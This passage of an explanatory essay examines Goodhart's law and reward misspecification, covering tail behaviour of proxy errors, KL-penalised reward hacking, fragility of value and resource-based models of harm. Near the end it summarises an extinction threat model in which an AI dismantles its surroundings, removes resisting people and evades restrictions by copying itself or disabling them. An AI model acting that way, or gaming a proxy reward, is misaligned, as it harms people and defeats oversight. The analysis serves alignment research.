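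Smith and Winkler's remedy for the curse is to be sceptical of high estimates. The decision maker starts with a prior, a view of how much such options are usually worth, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with each estimate. In the example, this means multiplying every U by 0.8. The adjusted scores are unbiased forecasts, so the decision maker is no longer disappointed on average. But the adjustment keeps the options in the same order, so the decision maker picks the same one and gets the same V.

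The adjustment changes the choice only if some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose one option has an estimate of 3 with a noise variance of 4, and another has an estimate of 2 with a noise variance of 0.25. With the same prior as before, the adjusted estimates are 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 for the first and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for the second, so the second is the better choice.

A decision maker can also be too sceptical. Someone who believes the noise varies as much as V does will halve every estimate. They will expect 1.5 from an option with U = 3 and get 2.4, which is 1.6 units of V for each unit of the adjusted score. The same choice can therefore disappoint, match expectations or exceed them, depending only on how the person adjusted the scores.

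Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, asks where the decision maker should get the prior. When there are many similar options, past results can supply it. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) combines information from many experiments to adjust each one's estimated effect, by an amount that can vary between experiments. For an unprecedented decision, the prior is closer to a guess.

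Raw measurements, such as the score on one exam or the result of an early drug trial, are usually the value plus noise, so selecting on them tends to produce a shortfall. Predictions fitted to past outcomes, such as a line through the results of earlier drug trials, are closer to unbiased forecasts, at least for similar cases. Selection therefore makes divergence one-sided for many common proxies, but the true value keeps rising with U in all three rows of the table.

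### Light and heavy tails

In these examples, V rises at the same rate however high U goes. Thomas and Kwa (2023) show in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that this depends on how often very large errors occur.

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution, which has a light tail. Fewer than 1% of values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. For example, if the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, doubling x makes such an error eight times rarer, no matter how large x is.

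Thomas and Kwa assume that U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V. They model optimisation by keeping only the options whose U is at least some threshold t, and then raising t. They prove two main results:

- Light-tailed error: suppose the chance that X exceeds t + 1, divided by the chance that it exceeds t, shrinks to zero as t grows. If V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected options then rises without limit.
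- Heavy-tailed error: suppose that when two independent errors have a very large sum, it is almost always because one of them is very large. If V's tail is also lighter than the error's by a wide enough margin, the average V of the selected options returns to what it was without any selection.

An invented example shows both effects. Half the options have V = 0 and half have V = 2, so the average V is 1. The light-tailed error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the heavy-tailed error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1.

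| Minimum U | Average V, light-tailed error | Average V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.32 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.03 |

An option with V = 0 needs an error of at least 5 to reach U = 5, while an option with V = 2 needs an error of only 3 or more. With normal errors, the second is thousands of times more likely, so almost all of the selected options have V = 2. The proof for light tails extends this comparison to any V. As the threshold rises, even a slightly larger error becomes much less likely than a smaller one, so options with a low V almost disappear from the selection.

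With heavy-tailed errors, the advantage of a high V fades. To reach U = 100, one kind of option needs an error of 100 and the other an error of 98, which is only 6% more likely. The selected options therefore contain the two kinds in almost the same proportions as before selection. The proof for heavy tails also has to rule out other ways of reaching the threshold. An option could reach it through an enormous V, but V's lighter tail makes this much rarer than an enormous error. It could also combine a fairly large V with a fairly large error, but that requires two unlikely values at once.

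If V has a much heavier tail than the error, the roles are reversed, and the highest scores come almost entirely from V.

### Why the best scores can go to worse options

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examine the correlation between U and V among the top-scoring options in the same model. They call a fall in this correlation to about zero a weak Goodhart's law, and a fall below zero a strong one. The table shows how average V changes in five of their set-ups, all with independent error. A power law is a type of heavy-tailed distribution, like the one in the example above.

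| True value V | Error | Average V as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to 0.5 |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising, and U becomes an almost perfect guide |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Rises, then falls under very strong selection |

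V can still be rising when the correlation is near zero. In the first row, each extra unit of U brings as much V as before, even as the correlation among the top scores slowly approaches zero. The correlation falls because those scores are close together, so the noise hides most of the relationship.

The correlation becomes negative under power-law error because options that need a larger error to pass the threshold also tend to pass it by more. With the heavy-tailed error from the earlier example, errors of at least x average 1.5x. If the minimum U is 10, an option with V = 0 needs an error of at least 10. Such errors average 15, so its average score if it passes is 15. An option with V = 2 needs an error of at least 8. Those average 12, so its average score if it passes is 14. Among the options that pass, the worse ones have higher scores on average, so raising the threshold removes a larger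 share of the better ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that a high overall correlation does little to guarantee safety. By their rule of thumb, if U and V have a correlation of 0.9, selection should be no stricter than roughly the top half. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule is far too cautious for some of their examples. When V and the error both follow power laws in one example, V starts to fall only when selection reaches about the top one in four million, whereas the rule would limit selection to about the top one in 256.

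They also tried log-normal error, which is heavy-tailed but does not follow a power law. Their calculations suggested that V rises, falls and then rises again to a higher peak, though they warn that the numbers may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, V must eventually return to its average, because Thomas and Kwa's theorem applies to log-normal error.

### Why independent error cannot cause a net loss

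El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe strong selection under power-law error as harmful because they compare V with its peak. Thomas and Kwa call V's return to its unselected average "catastrophic Goodhart", meaning that optimisation has achieved nothing. Neither description implies that V falls below that average.

Thomas and Kwa leave as an exercise the proof that selection can't lower the average V. In a group of options whose errors all have the same size x, an option passes the threshold t if its V is at least t − x. Selection removes the options with the lowest V, so the average V of the rest of the group stays the same or rises. This is true for every size of error. Because the error is independent of V, every group starts with the same average V, so the selected options from all the groups together can't have a lower average V than the full set of options.

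Independent error can therefore produce a shortfall and a decline from the peak, but not a net loss compared with choosing at random from the same options. For a language model, choosing at random means taking an ordinary answer from the original model. In other cases, the average option might be much worse than what people have now.

### Penalties for moving away from the original model

AI developers often train a language model with a penalty on KL divergence instead of selecting among its answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether this penalty protects V from errors in the reward.

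They proved that if the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original in KL divergence, with almost no improvement in V. Suppose the original model's answers earn a reward above x with probability 1/x³, so one answer in a billion earns more than 1,000. A new model gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the original. Its average reward rises by about 10 or more, but its KL divergence from the original is only 0.15 nats, about a tenth of the divergence produced by picking the best of 10 answers.

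If the new model instead gives answers with a reward above a million, only one in 100,000 of its answers has to be of this kind for it to gain as much, and the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. V hardly changes if it is light-tailed, because nearly all of the model's answers are the same as before. The χ² measure that Laidlaw and colleagues used would easily detect both models, because it would be about 100,000 for the first and 100 million for the second.

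If the errors are light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets V rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will find the harmful solutions when the errors are heavy-tailed, since many other policies also earn high rewards. A reward with an upper limit would rule out the harmful solutions.

They then tested two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for answers written by a language model were roughly normal, which indicates a light tail. Its scores for random text were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched for text that it would score extremely highly, but the best they found scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. The language model was so unlikely to write this text that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the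 average reward by less than 0.03.

These results help to explain the gold-model experiments, where rare but very large errors were one possible cause of the fall in the gold reward. If the errors were light-tailed, they could not have caused the fall in that way, and the remaining cause would be errors that depend on V, as in Gao and colleagues' explanation. The evidence is indirect, though, because Kwa and colleagues tested different reward models and measured the tails of the rewards instead of the errors.

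### Errors that depend on the true value

Selection on U can push V below its average if large overestimates are more common among bad options than among good ones. This can happen even when the proxy is unbiased for both. Suppose half of the options are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = −1), so the average is 0. The proxy makes these errors:

- For good options, the error is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
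- For bad options, the error is usually 0, but it is +10 for one option in 200 and −10 for another one in 200.

The error has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups. Without selection, average V is 0. If people keep only options with a U of at least 2, nearly all the options they keep are good, and average V is 0.98. But no good option can have a U above 2, so with any higher threshold, every option that passes is bad and average V is −1.

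In this example, V can't fall below −1, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct one in which the V of the selected options falls without limit as selection on U gets stricter. The error in their example averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, but its tail is thickest where V is lowest.

Making a proxy more accurate for the best options can make selection less useful. Let V be normal with a standard deviation of 1, and let the error be normal with a standard deviation of 2. If the error affects every option, average V rises by 0.2 for each unit of the proxy score U. If the proxy instead measures V perfectly except where V is between −1 and 1, the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre options with very large errors, and average V approaches 1 instead of rising without limit.

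In practice, the error and V are probably dependent. Thomas and Kwa give the example of people rating plans for AI safety research. Complicated plans probably have larger effects, good or bad, and are also harder to judge, so the sizes of V and the error will be related. Dependence can also help, since some very good work is easy to check, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can verify.

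El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple recommendation system whose designers underestimate how strongly past recommendations shape what users want. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy and the true value had a correlation of 0.8. The best version had a true value of 56,539, but the version with the highest proxy score had a true value of 986. We can't tell from these figures whether that version was worse than the average one.

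### Whether a decline is the default

*Take Goodhart Seriously* uses El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results to argue that general-purpose AI can avoid a strong Goodhart's law only if the proxy's error has a thinner tail than the true value. The paper considers this unlikely because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves out. Nobody can check the tail, since that would require a mathematical description of what people want. Developers therefore can't know in advance when further optimisation will begin to do harm. The paper recommends limiting optimisation on principle, for example by stopping training early or restricting the model's size.

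The condition on tails is stricter than necessary. In the example with a standard deviation of 1 for V and 2 for the error, the error has the thicker tail, but V keeps rising with U as long as V and the error are independent. Leaving out many dimensions doesn't guarantee a heavy tail either, because the sum of many small, independent errors tends to be close to normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a better reason to expect heavy tails. A widely used system changes the people and data around it, and such feedback loops can produce power laws. They call their discussion of this speculative.

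The paper also warns that the true value could fall without limit. Heavy tails alone don't support this warning, because the result requires the error to depend on V. Evidence that the options a proxy overrates most are also especially bad would support it.

The claim that developers can't find the turning point in advance is more convincing, since they can't tell from the proxy's score how much of it is error. But a fixed limit on optimisation can forgo further gains in V, as Karwowski and colleagues' cautious stopping rule often does.

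## How the structure of values could make divergence harmful

Errors in a proxy U can push the true value V below its average if they tend to be larger when V is low, but not if they are independent of V. A proxy that leaves out something people need has such errors, because the options that score highest often give up the missing thing to get more of everything else. How much harm this does depends on whether more of the other things can make up for the loss. If it can't, that might be the fact Armstrong was looking for, which is true of human values but false of their mirror image.

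### The claim that value is fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, made the best-known case for this in his essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something that has inherited human values in detail shapes it. To show why, he imagines minds that have almost all human values but lack one:

- A mind that never got bored might replay a single excellent experience until the end of time.
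- A mind that valued feelings but not what they refer to might feel that it had made discoveries, found love and helped its friends without doing any of these things.
- A mind that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky isn't sure that this is possible.

People often use "fragility of value" to mean that losing any one component of human values would destroy most of the value. Yudkowsky himself makes the weaker claim that some losses would do this, but not all.

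Yudkowsky also doubts that a mind would develop the missing value, boredom, on its own. Trying new things helps any mind find better ones, but he expects most minds that maximise a goal to explore only while it is useful, and then repeat the best thing they have found. On his account, the human wish for novelty for its own sake is an accident of evolution.

The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with this conclusion. In the discussion under *What is human morals and metamorals*, he asked whether it meant the universe was terribly lucky to have produced human-like values. One reply is that any intelligent species would approve of whatever values it had evolved, and so would think itself lucky.

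Katja Grace, an AI researcher, makes a more practical criticism in *But exactly how complex and fragile*. She points out that Yudkowsky's examples leave out a value entirely, like a description of a face that omits the nostrils. A machine learning system trained on many faces instead produces faces that are slightly wrong in many ways, but most of them still look like faces. She expects learned descriptions of human values to be much closer to the truth than handwritten ones. Even a handwritten description might be good if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years.

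One commenter replied that any maximiser would find and exploit the bugs in its model of human morality. The reward-model experiments partly support both sides, since optimising against a learned proxy first produced large gains and then a decline.

Grace also argues that a flawed set of values is much less dangerous if people can keep correcting it. Companies and political systems already pursue goals that differ from what people want, and laws and social pressure keep correcting them. The outcome with AI may therefore depend on whether people can correct it faster than its influence grows. This is a good reply to the claim that small errors doom the future, but it leaves open what happens to V if nobody intervenes.

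### Omissions and small errors

Armstrong's *On the fragility of values* gives a simple model in which value has a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and the world is only as good as the worst of them. If a designer writes down 99 of them but forgets autonomy, an AI that maximises the resulting proxy has no reason to raise autonomy above zero, so the true value is probably zero too.

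In the same model, a different kind of error can leave most of the value intact. Suppose the designer includes all hundred components but adds a mistaken term that is always between 0 and 1. The AI would give up true value only if it gained at least as much from the mistaken term, and it can gain at most 1 that way. So if the best attainable value is 1,000, the AI achieves at least 999.

This guarantee is useful only if the error is small compared with the value at stake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose proxy leaves nothing out but gives a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal, which is valuable only as a step towards the final one. Reaching the final goal gives a large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. The agent can also stay at the intermediate goal and collect M/20 at every step.

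If each trip to the final goal takes 100 steps, the agent earns about M/100 per step by making these trips. Under the proxy, it earns five times as much by staying put, so it never reaches the final goal. A person who came to value money slightly for its own sake might similarly keep earning it and never spend any. The error is only a twentieth of the reward for the final goal, but it is larger than the average reward per step from pursuing that goal.

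### Four goods and one budget

In a comment on *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong suggests that restating fragility in terms of simple underlying variables could explain why people expect V to decrease.

In a simple example, four goods share a budget of 4 and start at 1 each. The proxy is the average of the first three goods, and whoever maximises it divides the budget equally among them. The fourth good falls to 0 and the others rise to 4/3 each. Whether this change is harmful depends on how the four goods combine to produce value.

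One possibility is the smooth minimum, a softened version of "as good as the worst component":

V = −(1/k) × ln(mean of e^(−kx)),

where x is the amount of each good. The scarcest good has the largest e^(−kx), so it has the most influence on the result. If k is close to 0, the smooth minimum is almost the same as the average, and if k is very large, it is almost the same as the true minimum. For k = 1, the four terms after optimisation are 1, 0.264, 0.264 and 0.264. Their mean is 0.448, which gives a value of 0.80.

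In the last column of the table, the budget also doubles to 8, so each of the three counted goods rises to 2.67.

| Value is | At the start | After maximising the proxy | After maximising it with a budget of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest good | 1 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| The sum | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| The sum of the square roots | 4 | 3.46 | 4.90 |
| The smooth minimum, k = 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| The smooth minimum, k = 5 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
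| The smallest good | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The product | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ignores the fourth good in every row, but the result ranges from a gain to a total loss. Leaving out a good therefore causes harm only if V also favours balance, so that a loss of one good matters more than an equal gain in another.

If value V is the amount of the smallest good, V and its mirror image V′ = 2U − V both match the proxy U whenever the four goods rise and fall together. When the fourth good disappears, U rises from 1 to 1.33, V falls from 1 to 0, and V′ rises from 1 to 2.67. V′ rises partly because the scarcest good has become scarcer, which few people want. A preference for balance would therefore explain why people expect divergence to be harmful, provided they want to keep what the proxy leaves out in balance with the rest.

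Diminishing returns are a mild form of this preference, which is why the sum of the square roots falls. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that pursuing a single proxy seems bad because people already know their values have features like this. Suppose there is a 60% chance that only good A matters and a 40% chance that only good B does, and the budget is 10. If value is proportional to the amount of the good, spending everything on A, the likelier proxy, is best, with an expected value of 6 compared with 5 for an even split. If value is the square root of the amount, an even split is better, with an expected value of 2.24 compared with 1.90 for spending everything on A.

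The table also shows that a growing budget can sometimes make up for the neglect of one good. With the fourth good at 0, the smooth minimum cannot exceed (ln 4)/k, however large the budget. This limit is 1.39 for k = 1, so a large enough budget brings value above its starting level of 1. For k = 5 the limit is 0.28, so value cannot return to its starting level.

The number of goods also matters. If one of a hundred goods is forgotten and the budget is 100, value falls from 1 to 0.99 at k = 1 and to 0.82 at k = 5, but the strict minimum still falls to 0. Armstrong's model with a hundred components is so fragile because it uses a strict minimum.

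### Which variables the proxy uses

Armstrong adds that values would be much less fragile if people used different underlying variables, such as smooth minima of the original ones. Measuring these variables would indirectly measure every original good, so forgetting one variable would do less damage.

In medicine, for example, someone who lists the organs a treatment should protect but forgets the liver may approve a drug that destroys it. Measuring survival makes the list unnecessary, because a patient dies if any vital organ fails. The heart drugs in the CAST trial improved one component of health, the rate of premature beats, but survival got worse.

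Suppose people measure the same four goods in pairs, and each pair is worth as much as its scarcer member. The pairs are goods 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1. A proxy that adds up the first three pairs and omits the last still depends on all four goods. Dividing the budget of 4 equally among the first three goods now scores only 2.67, because the third pair is worth nothing. The highest possible score is 3, which requires keeping every good at 1, so omitting the last pair does no harm in this case.

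Whether value is fragile therefore depends partly on how people describe it. The danger is still real, because the proxies people use are often narrow and easy to measure, like premature heartbeats or the number of shoes. But because the description matters, a proxy that falls when any part of a system fails is safer than a list of parts.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

The four goods share a budget, so the proxy can rise only if the optimiser takes resources from the fourth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. Their model makes these assumptions:

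- People care about several features of the world, and the proxy depends on only some of them. The rest are unmentioned features.
- The proxy is continuous and rises whenever any feature it counts rises. The true value does the same for all the features.
- Every feature uses up part of a limited budget, so more of any one of them always costs something.
- Each feature has a lower bound, the least of it that there can be.
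- The optimiser eventually makes the proxy as high as possible, and the world settles into a single state.

Under these assumptions, every feature the proxy omits ends at its lower bound. If one were higher, the optimiser could reduce it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

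The assumption about the budget is doubtful in some real cases. In India, pupils' progress in science didn't take resources from the rewarded subjects. In Holmström and Milgrom's model of teachers' effort, work on one task can make another easier. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* gives the example of carbon dioxide, which the modern world produces in huge quantities although nobody is trying to maximise it. He thinks autonomy might similarly survive because it helps people achieve other things.

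Armstrong replied that most things nobody maximises don't appear as by-products. Of all the molecules that could exist, the modern world makes only a few in large amounts. This is a fair point about things chosen at random, but people often care about the same things that make an economy or a school work. Optimising the proxy would still protect a useful by-product only up to the amount that helps the proxy.

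V may not fall even when an unmentioned feature drops to its lower bound, as the sum of the four goods shows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a second theorem about harm. For any level of V, however low, maximising the proxy eventually brings V below that level if the lower bound of an unmentioned feature is low enough.

This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when V and the budget meet a condition called compactness. For any level of V, the states within the budget that reach that level must form a closed set that doesn't stretch endlessly in any direction. So changing the world further and further in one direction eventually exceeds the budget or makes the world bad. The condition ignores the lower bounds.

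Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as how much V people get for each unit of budget they spend on it. They show that compactness holds if sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the feature grows, provided that value and cost are both sums over the features and the cost of each feature never rises too slowly. Sensitivity can shrink because each addition to the feature adds less value or because it is more expensive. Optimization can therefore lead to harm even when value is a plain sum of the features, if additions become more expensive.

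Their example is a system that recommends posts. V is the sum of advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of posts and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. In their simulation, V rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It ended below its starting level whichever two of the four features the proxy counted.

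Suppose that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of the four can fall below 0. V starts at 16. If the system reaches a point where all four are at 5, V rises to 20. Once the system has maximised the proxy, revenue and engagement quality are at 7.07 each and the other two are at 0, so V has fallen to 14.1. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget, but raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13, so the last gains in revenue require much larger reductions in diversity and well-being.

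Sensitivity also explains why a proxy can work well at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small increases in the proxy also raise V if the proxy counts the features with the highest sensitivity and the optimiser wastes nothing. People could then replace the proxy as the sensitivities change.

### When neglect causes a net loss

Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, criticises compactness for being both too weak and too strong. His main example has two features, x for happiness and y for beauty. V is x + y, neither can fall below 0, and the budget requires that

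2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The proxy is x alone. It is highest when y = 0, where 2^x can be as high as 19 and x is about 4.25. V is then also about 4.25, but its highest possible value is about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32.

| Starting point (x, y) | V at the start | V after maximising x | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 |

This example satisfies compactness, but the proxy causes a net loss from only one of the two starting points. The second theorem guarantees harm only if the lower bound is low enough, and here y cannot fall below 0, which limits the damage. If y could fall to −10, x would rise only to 4.32 and V would fall to −5.68, a net loss from either starting point. Compactness alone is therefore not enough to show that a given proxy will do harm.

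The compactness requirement is too strong because it rules out any V that has a lower limit. If V can't fall below some level, every state within the budget is at least that good. The budget alone lets features fall without limit, so the set of these states is unbounded and therefore not compact. But people can surely lose by pursuing a proxy even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth applies a function to x + y that maps every total into the range from 0 to 1 and keeps the same order. Compactness then fails, but maximising x still leads to the same bad state.

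Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state where V is as high as possible, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound.
- Actual Balance: some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound at the start, and every feasible state in which it is at its lower bound is worse than the start.

Together with the first theorem, Minimal Balance guarantees only that maximising the proxy falls short of the best possible result. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, and V ends about 2.4 below its best possible level. If measuring and maximising V directly would take resources worth more than 2.4 units of V, people would do better to use the proxy.

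Actual Balance guarantees a net loss. It holds from (3, 3), because no state without beauty that fits the budget has a total above 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2), where the total is 4. It can also fail if resources grow. With a budget of 100 instead of 20, maximising x would give a total of 6.63, higher than at either starting point.

Both conditions also need less precise information about V than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank.

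Neth considers Actual Balance plausible because the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. In his example, a university department that counts publications might improve its research by publishing more papers of slightly less significance, but no number of worthless papers would improve it. But Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it is meant to support. The first theorem already implies that the unmentioned features will reach their lower bounds, and Actual Balance adds that losing one of them completely is worse than changing nothing. Stating the condition helps identify what someone has to establish, but it isn't evidence that the condition holds for any particular proxy.

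The conditions also describe only where optimisation ends. They don't show how strongly someone must pursue the proxy before V starts to fall, and few people pursue a proxy until everything else is at its minimum. Neth suggests stopping when things seem to be getting worse and looking for a better proxy. He admits the decline can be hard to notice, since V may depend on features nobody can measure and the harm may be delayed. He makes a similar objection to replacing the proxy as sensitivities change, because anyone who could measure the sensitivity of every feature would hardly need a proxy.

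### Whether human values resemble a minimum

Human values can't be a strict minimum, where an outcome is only as good as its smallest component of value. One commenter on *On the fragility of values* imagines an AI that could make 999 components of value a thousand times larger, but only by reducing the remaining one by 0.001%. If the reduced component were already the smallest, the change would lower the minimum, but almost everyone would want it.

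Surveys also show that people will trade one good for another. Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos, in *Would you choose to be happy*, found that people in the UK and the US trade happiness against income, physical health, family, career success and education. On average, they preferred happiness to everything except health. If people judged their lives only by the worst component, they would not give up any of that component for any amount of the others.

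It is harder to tell a sum from a smooth minimum. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected over a million hypothetical choices from 3,358 people about 126 aspects of well-being, and estimated how much a small improvement in each aspect is worth. But the value of small improvements to a balanced life reveals little about whether the aspects combine as a sum or as a smooth minimum. When the four goods in the earlier example are all at 1, a small increase in any of them raises both the smooth minimum and the average by a quarter as much, whatever k is.

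The difference appears when someone is very short of one good. If the fourth good is at 0 and the others are at 1.33, someone whose values follow the average would still trade them one for one. Someone with k = 1 would give up another good at a rate of about 3.8 units for each unit of the fourth, and someone with k = 5 at a rate of nearly 800. Researchers could therefore estimate k by comparing the choices of people who have plenty of a good with those of people who have almost none. Benjamin and colleagues also asked people to rate their current level of each aspect, which this test needs. Hypothetical choices may still differ from real ones, and we can't learn much about a world with none of a good from how people respond to losing a little of it.

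Armstrong offers a more realistic structure in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, where he divides the things people might care about into three groups:

- Valuable things, which add up, so that more of one can make up for less of another.
- Necessary things, such as the existence of conscious minds. Without them, the valuable things count for nothing.
- Things that are disastrous if they go below zero, as with severe suffering. Armstrong subtracts e^(−v) for each, where v is its level. The penalty is less than 0.01 at v = 5, but it is 148 at v = −5.

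Suppose two valuable things have values of 5 and 3, the necessary things are present and the penalty is negligible, so V is 8. Optimizing a proxy that ignores the second valuable thing might reduce it to 0 and raise the first to 9, which would increase V slightly to 9. Optimizing a proxy that ignores a necessary thing might raise both valuable things to 100 but eliminate the necessary one, which would reduce V to 0. Armstrong notes that putting something in the wrong group also causes harm, because a designer who treats a necessary thing as merely valuable will allow an AI to trade it away. This structure fits Yudkowsky's claim that only some losses would destroy nearly all value.

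In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest that the value of the future may be the product of many factors, so a future can do well on most of them and still lose most of its possible value. If nine factors are at 100% of their best level and one is at 10%, the average is 91% but the product is 10%. They call a moral view "easygoing" if many different futures come close to the best one on that view, and "fussy" otherwise. They find that most plausible views are fussy.

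*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* notes that the product model becomes extreme with hundreds of factors. A hundred factors at 63% each would leave about 10⁻²⁰ of the best possible value. The model also mainly describes shortfalls. As *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* notes, a future that achieves a tiny fraction of what is possible could still be vastly better than the world today. A net loss would occur only if a factor that people already have fell far enough to outweigh the gains in the others.

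The best evidence that values combine in something like a minimum comes from necessities. Patients who died in the CAST trial could not benefit from a steadier heartbeat, and no amount of art or money replaces food. For most other things, the surveys suggest that people accept substitutes, at least in small amounts. Human values are therefore probably close to a minimum for a few necessities and closer to a sum, with diminishing returns, for the rest. If so, this structure makes severe harm likely when strong optimization of a proxy uses up a necessity that the proxy leaves out, but it doesn't make severe harm the usual result of an omission.

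## A favourable starting point and the noticing of failures

Even if human values were a plain sum of many goods, pursuing a proxy U could still tend to lower the true value V, because the world may already suit people so well that a large change made for unrelated reasons is likely to make it worse. Harmful divergence may also only seem to be the rule, because people name and retell the cases where a proxy did harm and overlook those where it did good.

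### Paperclips and flying horses

In an online discussion of AI risk, one commenter asked how an AI that maximised the number of paperclips would affect a quantity nobody cares about, such as the ratio of bicycles on the moon to flying horses. Any general reason to expect such a quantity, Y, to fall would apply equally to 1 − Y, which is just as arbitrary. But 1 − Y rises whenever Y falls, so maximising paperclips should be as likely to raise an arbitrary quantity as to lower it.

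The commenter expected a different result for the number of happy people. People have arranged the world to keep that number up, and an AI that rearranged the world to make paperclips would probably disturb the arrangement.

A good starting position makes large unrelated changes harmful, but small ones may still be about as likely to help as to hurt. Suppose the best possible position is 1 unit to the right of the present one, and things get worse with distance from it. A random step of half a unit to the left or right is as likely to improve matters as to worsen them. A random step of 3 units makes things worse in either direction, because it ends 2 or 4 units from the best position instead of 1.

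A commenter on another of Armstrong's posts applied this idea to proxies in four steps:

1. People choose a proxy because it tracks V in the circumstances they know.
2. Pursuing the proxy hard changes those circumstances so much that the reasons for choosing it no longer hold.
3. From then on, pursuing it further is like acting at random as far as V is concerned.
4. If earlier efforts have raised V, random action is more likely to lower it than to raise it further.

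The last step depends on what people value. Someone who wanted the world to be as disordered as possible would gain from random action.

The same commenter gave an example with two goods, x and y, that share 20 units of a resource. The true value is V = x + 2y. People have only known y = 10, with x between 1 and 4, so they try to raise x without realising that y matters. The table uses x + 20 as the proxy, which puts it on the same scale as V without changing what anyone would do. It also includes Armstrong's mirror image, V′.

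| Stage | x | y | U = x + 20 | V = x + 2y | V′ = 2U − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 10 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| After using up the spare resources | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| After maximising x | 20 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Average of all possible combinations | 6.7 | 6.7 | 26.7 | 20 | 33.3 |

V and V′ both start at 22, which is above the average for V and well below the average for V′. Armstrong was looking for this kind of fact. It concerns how well off people already are, so it could hold even if human values had no special structure.

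The example also shows why it is hard to know when to stop. If people had been using all the available resources at the start, each extra unit of x would have reduced y by one unit, and V would have fallen immediately. If resources had been unlimited, V would never have had to fall. Someone who knew only the proxy couldn't tell these cases apart.

### An optimiser that takes what people need

Another participant in that discussion thought the danger from AI had little to do with the starting position. On this view, an AI gains the power to pursue its own goal by taking power from people, who then can't get what they want. The participant imagined someone who values only the sight of red, in a universe where red is scarce. This person starts in a poor position, but if they build an AI that pursues a slightly wrong version of their goal, it will still take the resources they could have used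 to find more red.

V can hardly fall in this case because it started low, but the person loses the chance to raise it. They end up worse off than they would otherwise have been, though not necessarily worse off than they are now. The same distinction came up in the paperclip discussion, where the commenter accepted that a powerful AI would generally make other goals harder to achieve, even if it didn't always lower their current level.

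A fuller version of the resource argument appears in work by Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*. They examine the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an AI pursues it to the extreme, leads to human extinction. The argument has four premises:

- People can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as happiness are hard to express in terms of physics.
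- An imperfect goal gives an AI reasons to disrupt its surroundings, since it can dismantle almost anything for resources.
- People depend on their bodies and environment, so extreme disruption would kill them. They might also resist, which would give the AI a reason to remove them first.
- Restrictions won't hold a sufficiently powerful AI. It could act through other people, build copies of itself, disable the restrictions or find a method its designers hadn't foreseen.

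Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. They add in a footnote to the second premise that people and nature have already optimised the present environment far from its disordered default. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and an AI that took resources from a well-arranged world would do harm in both ways.

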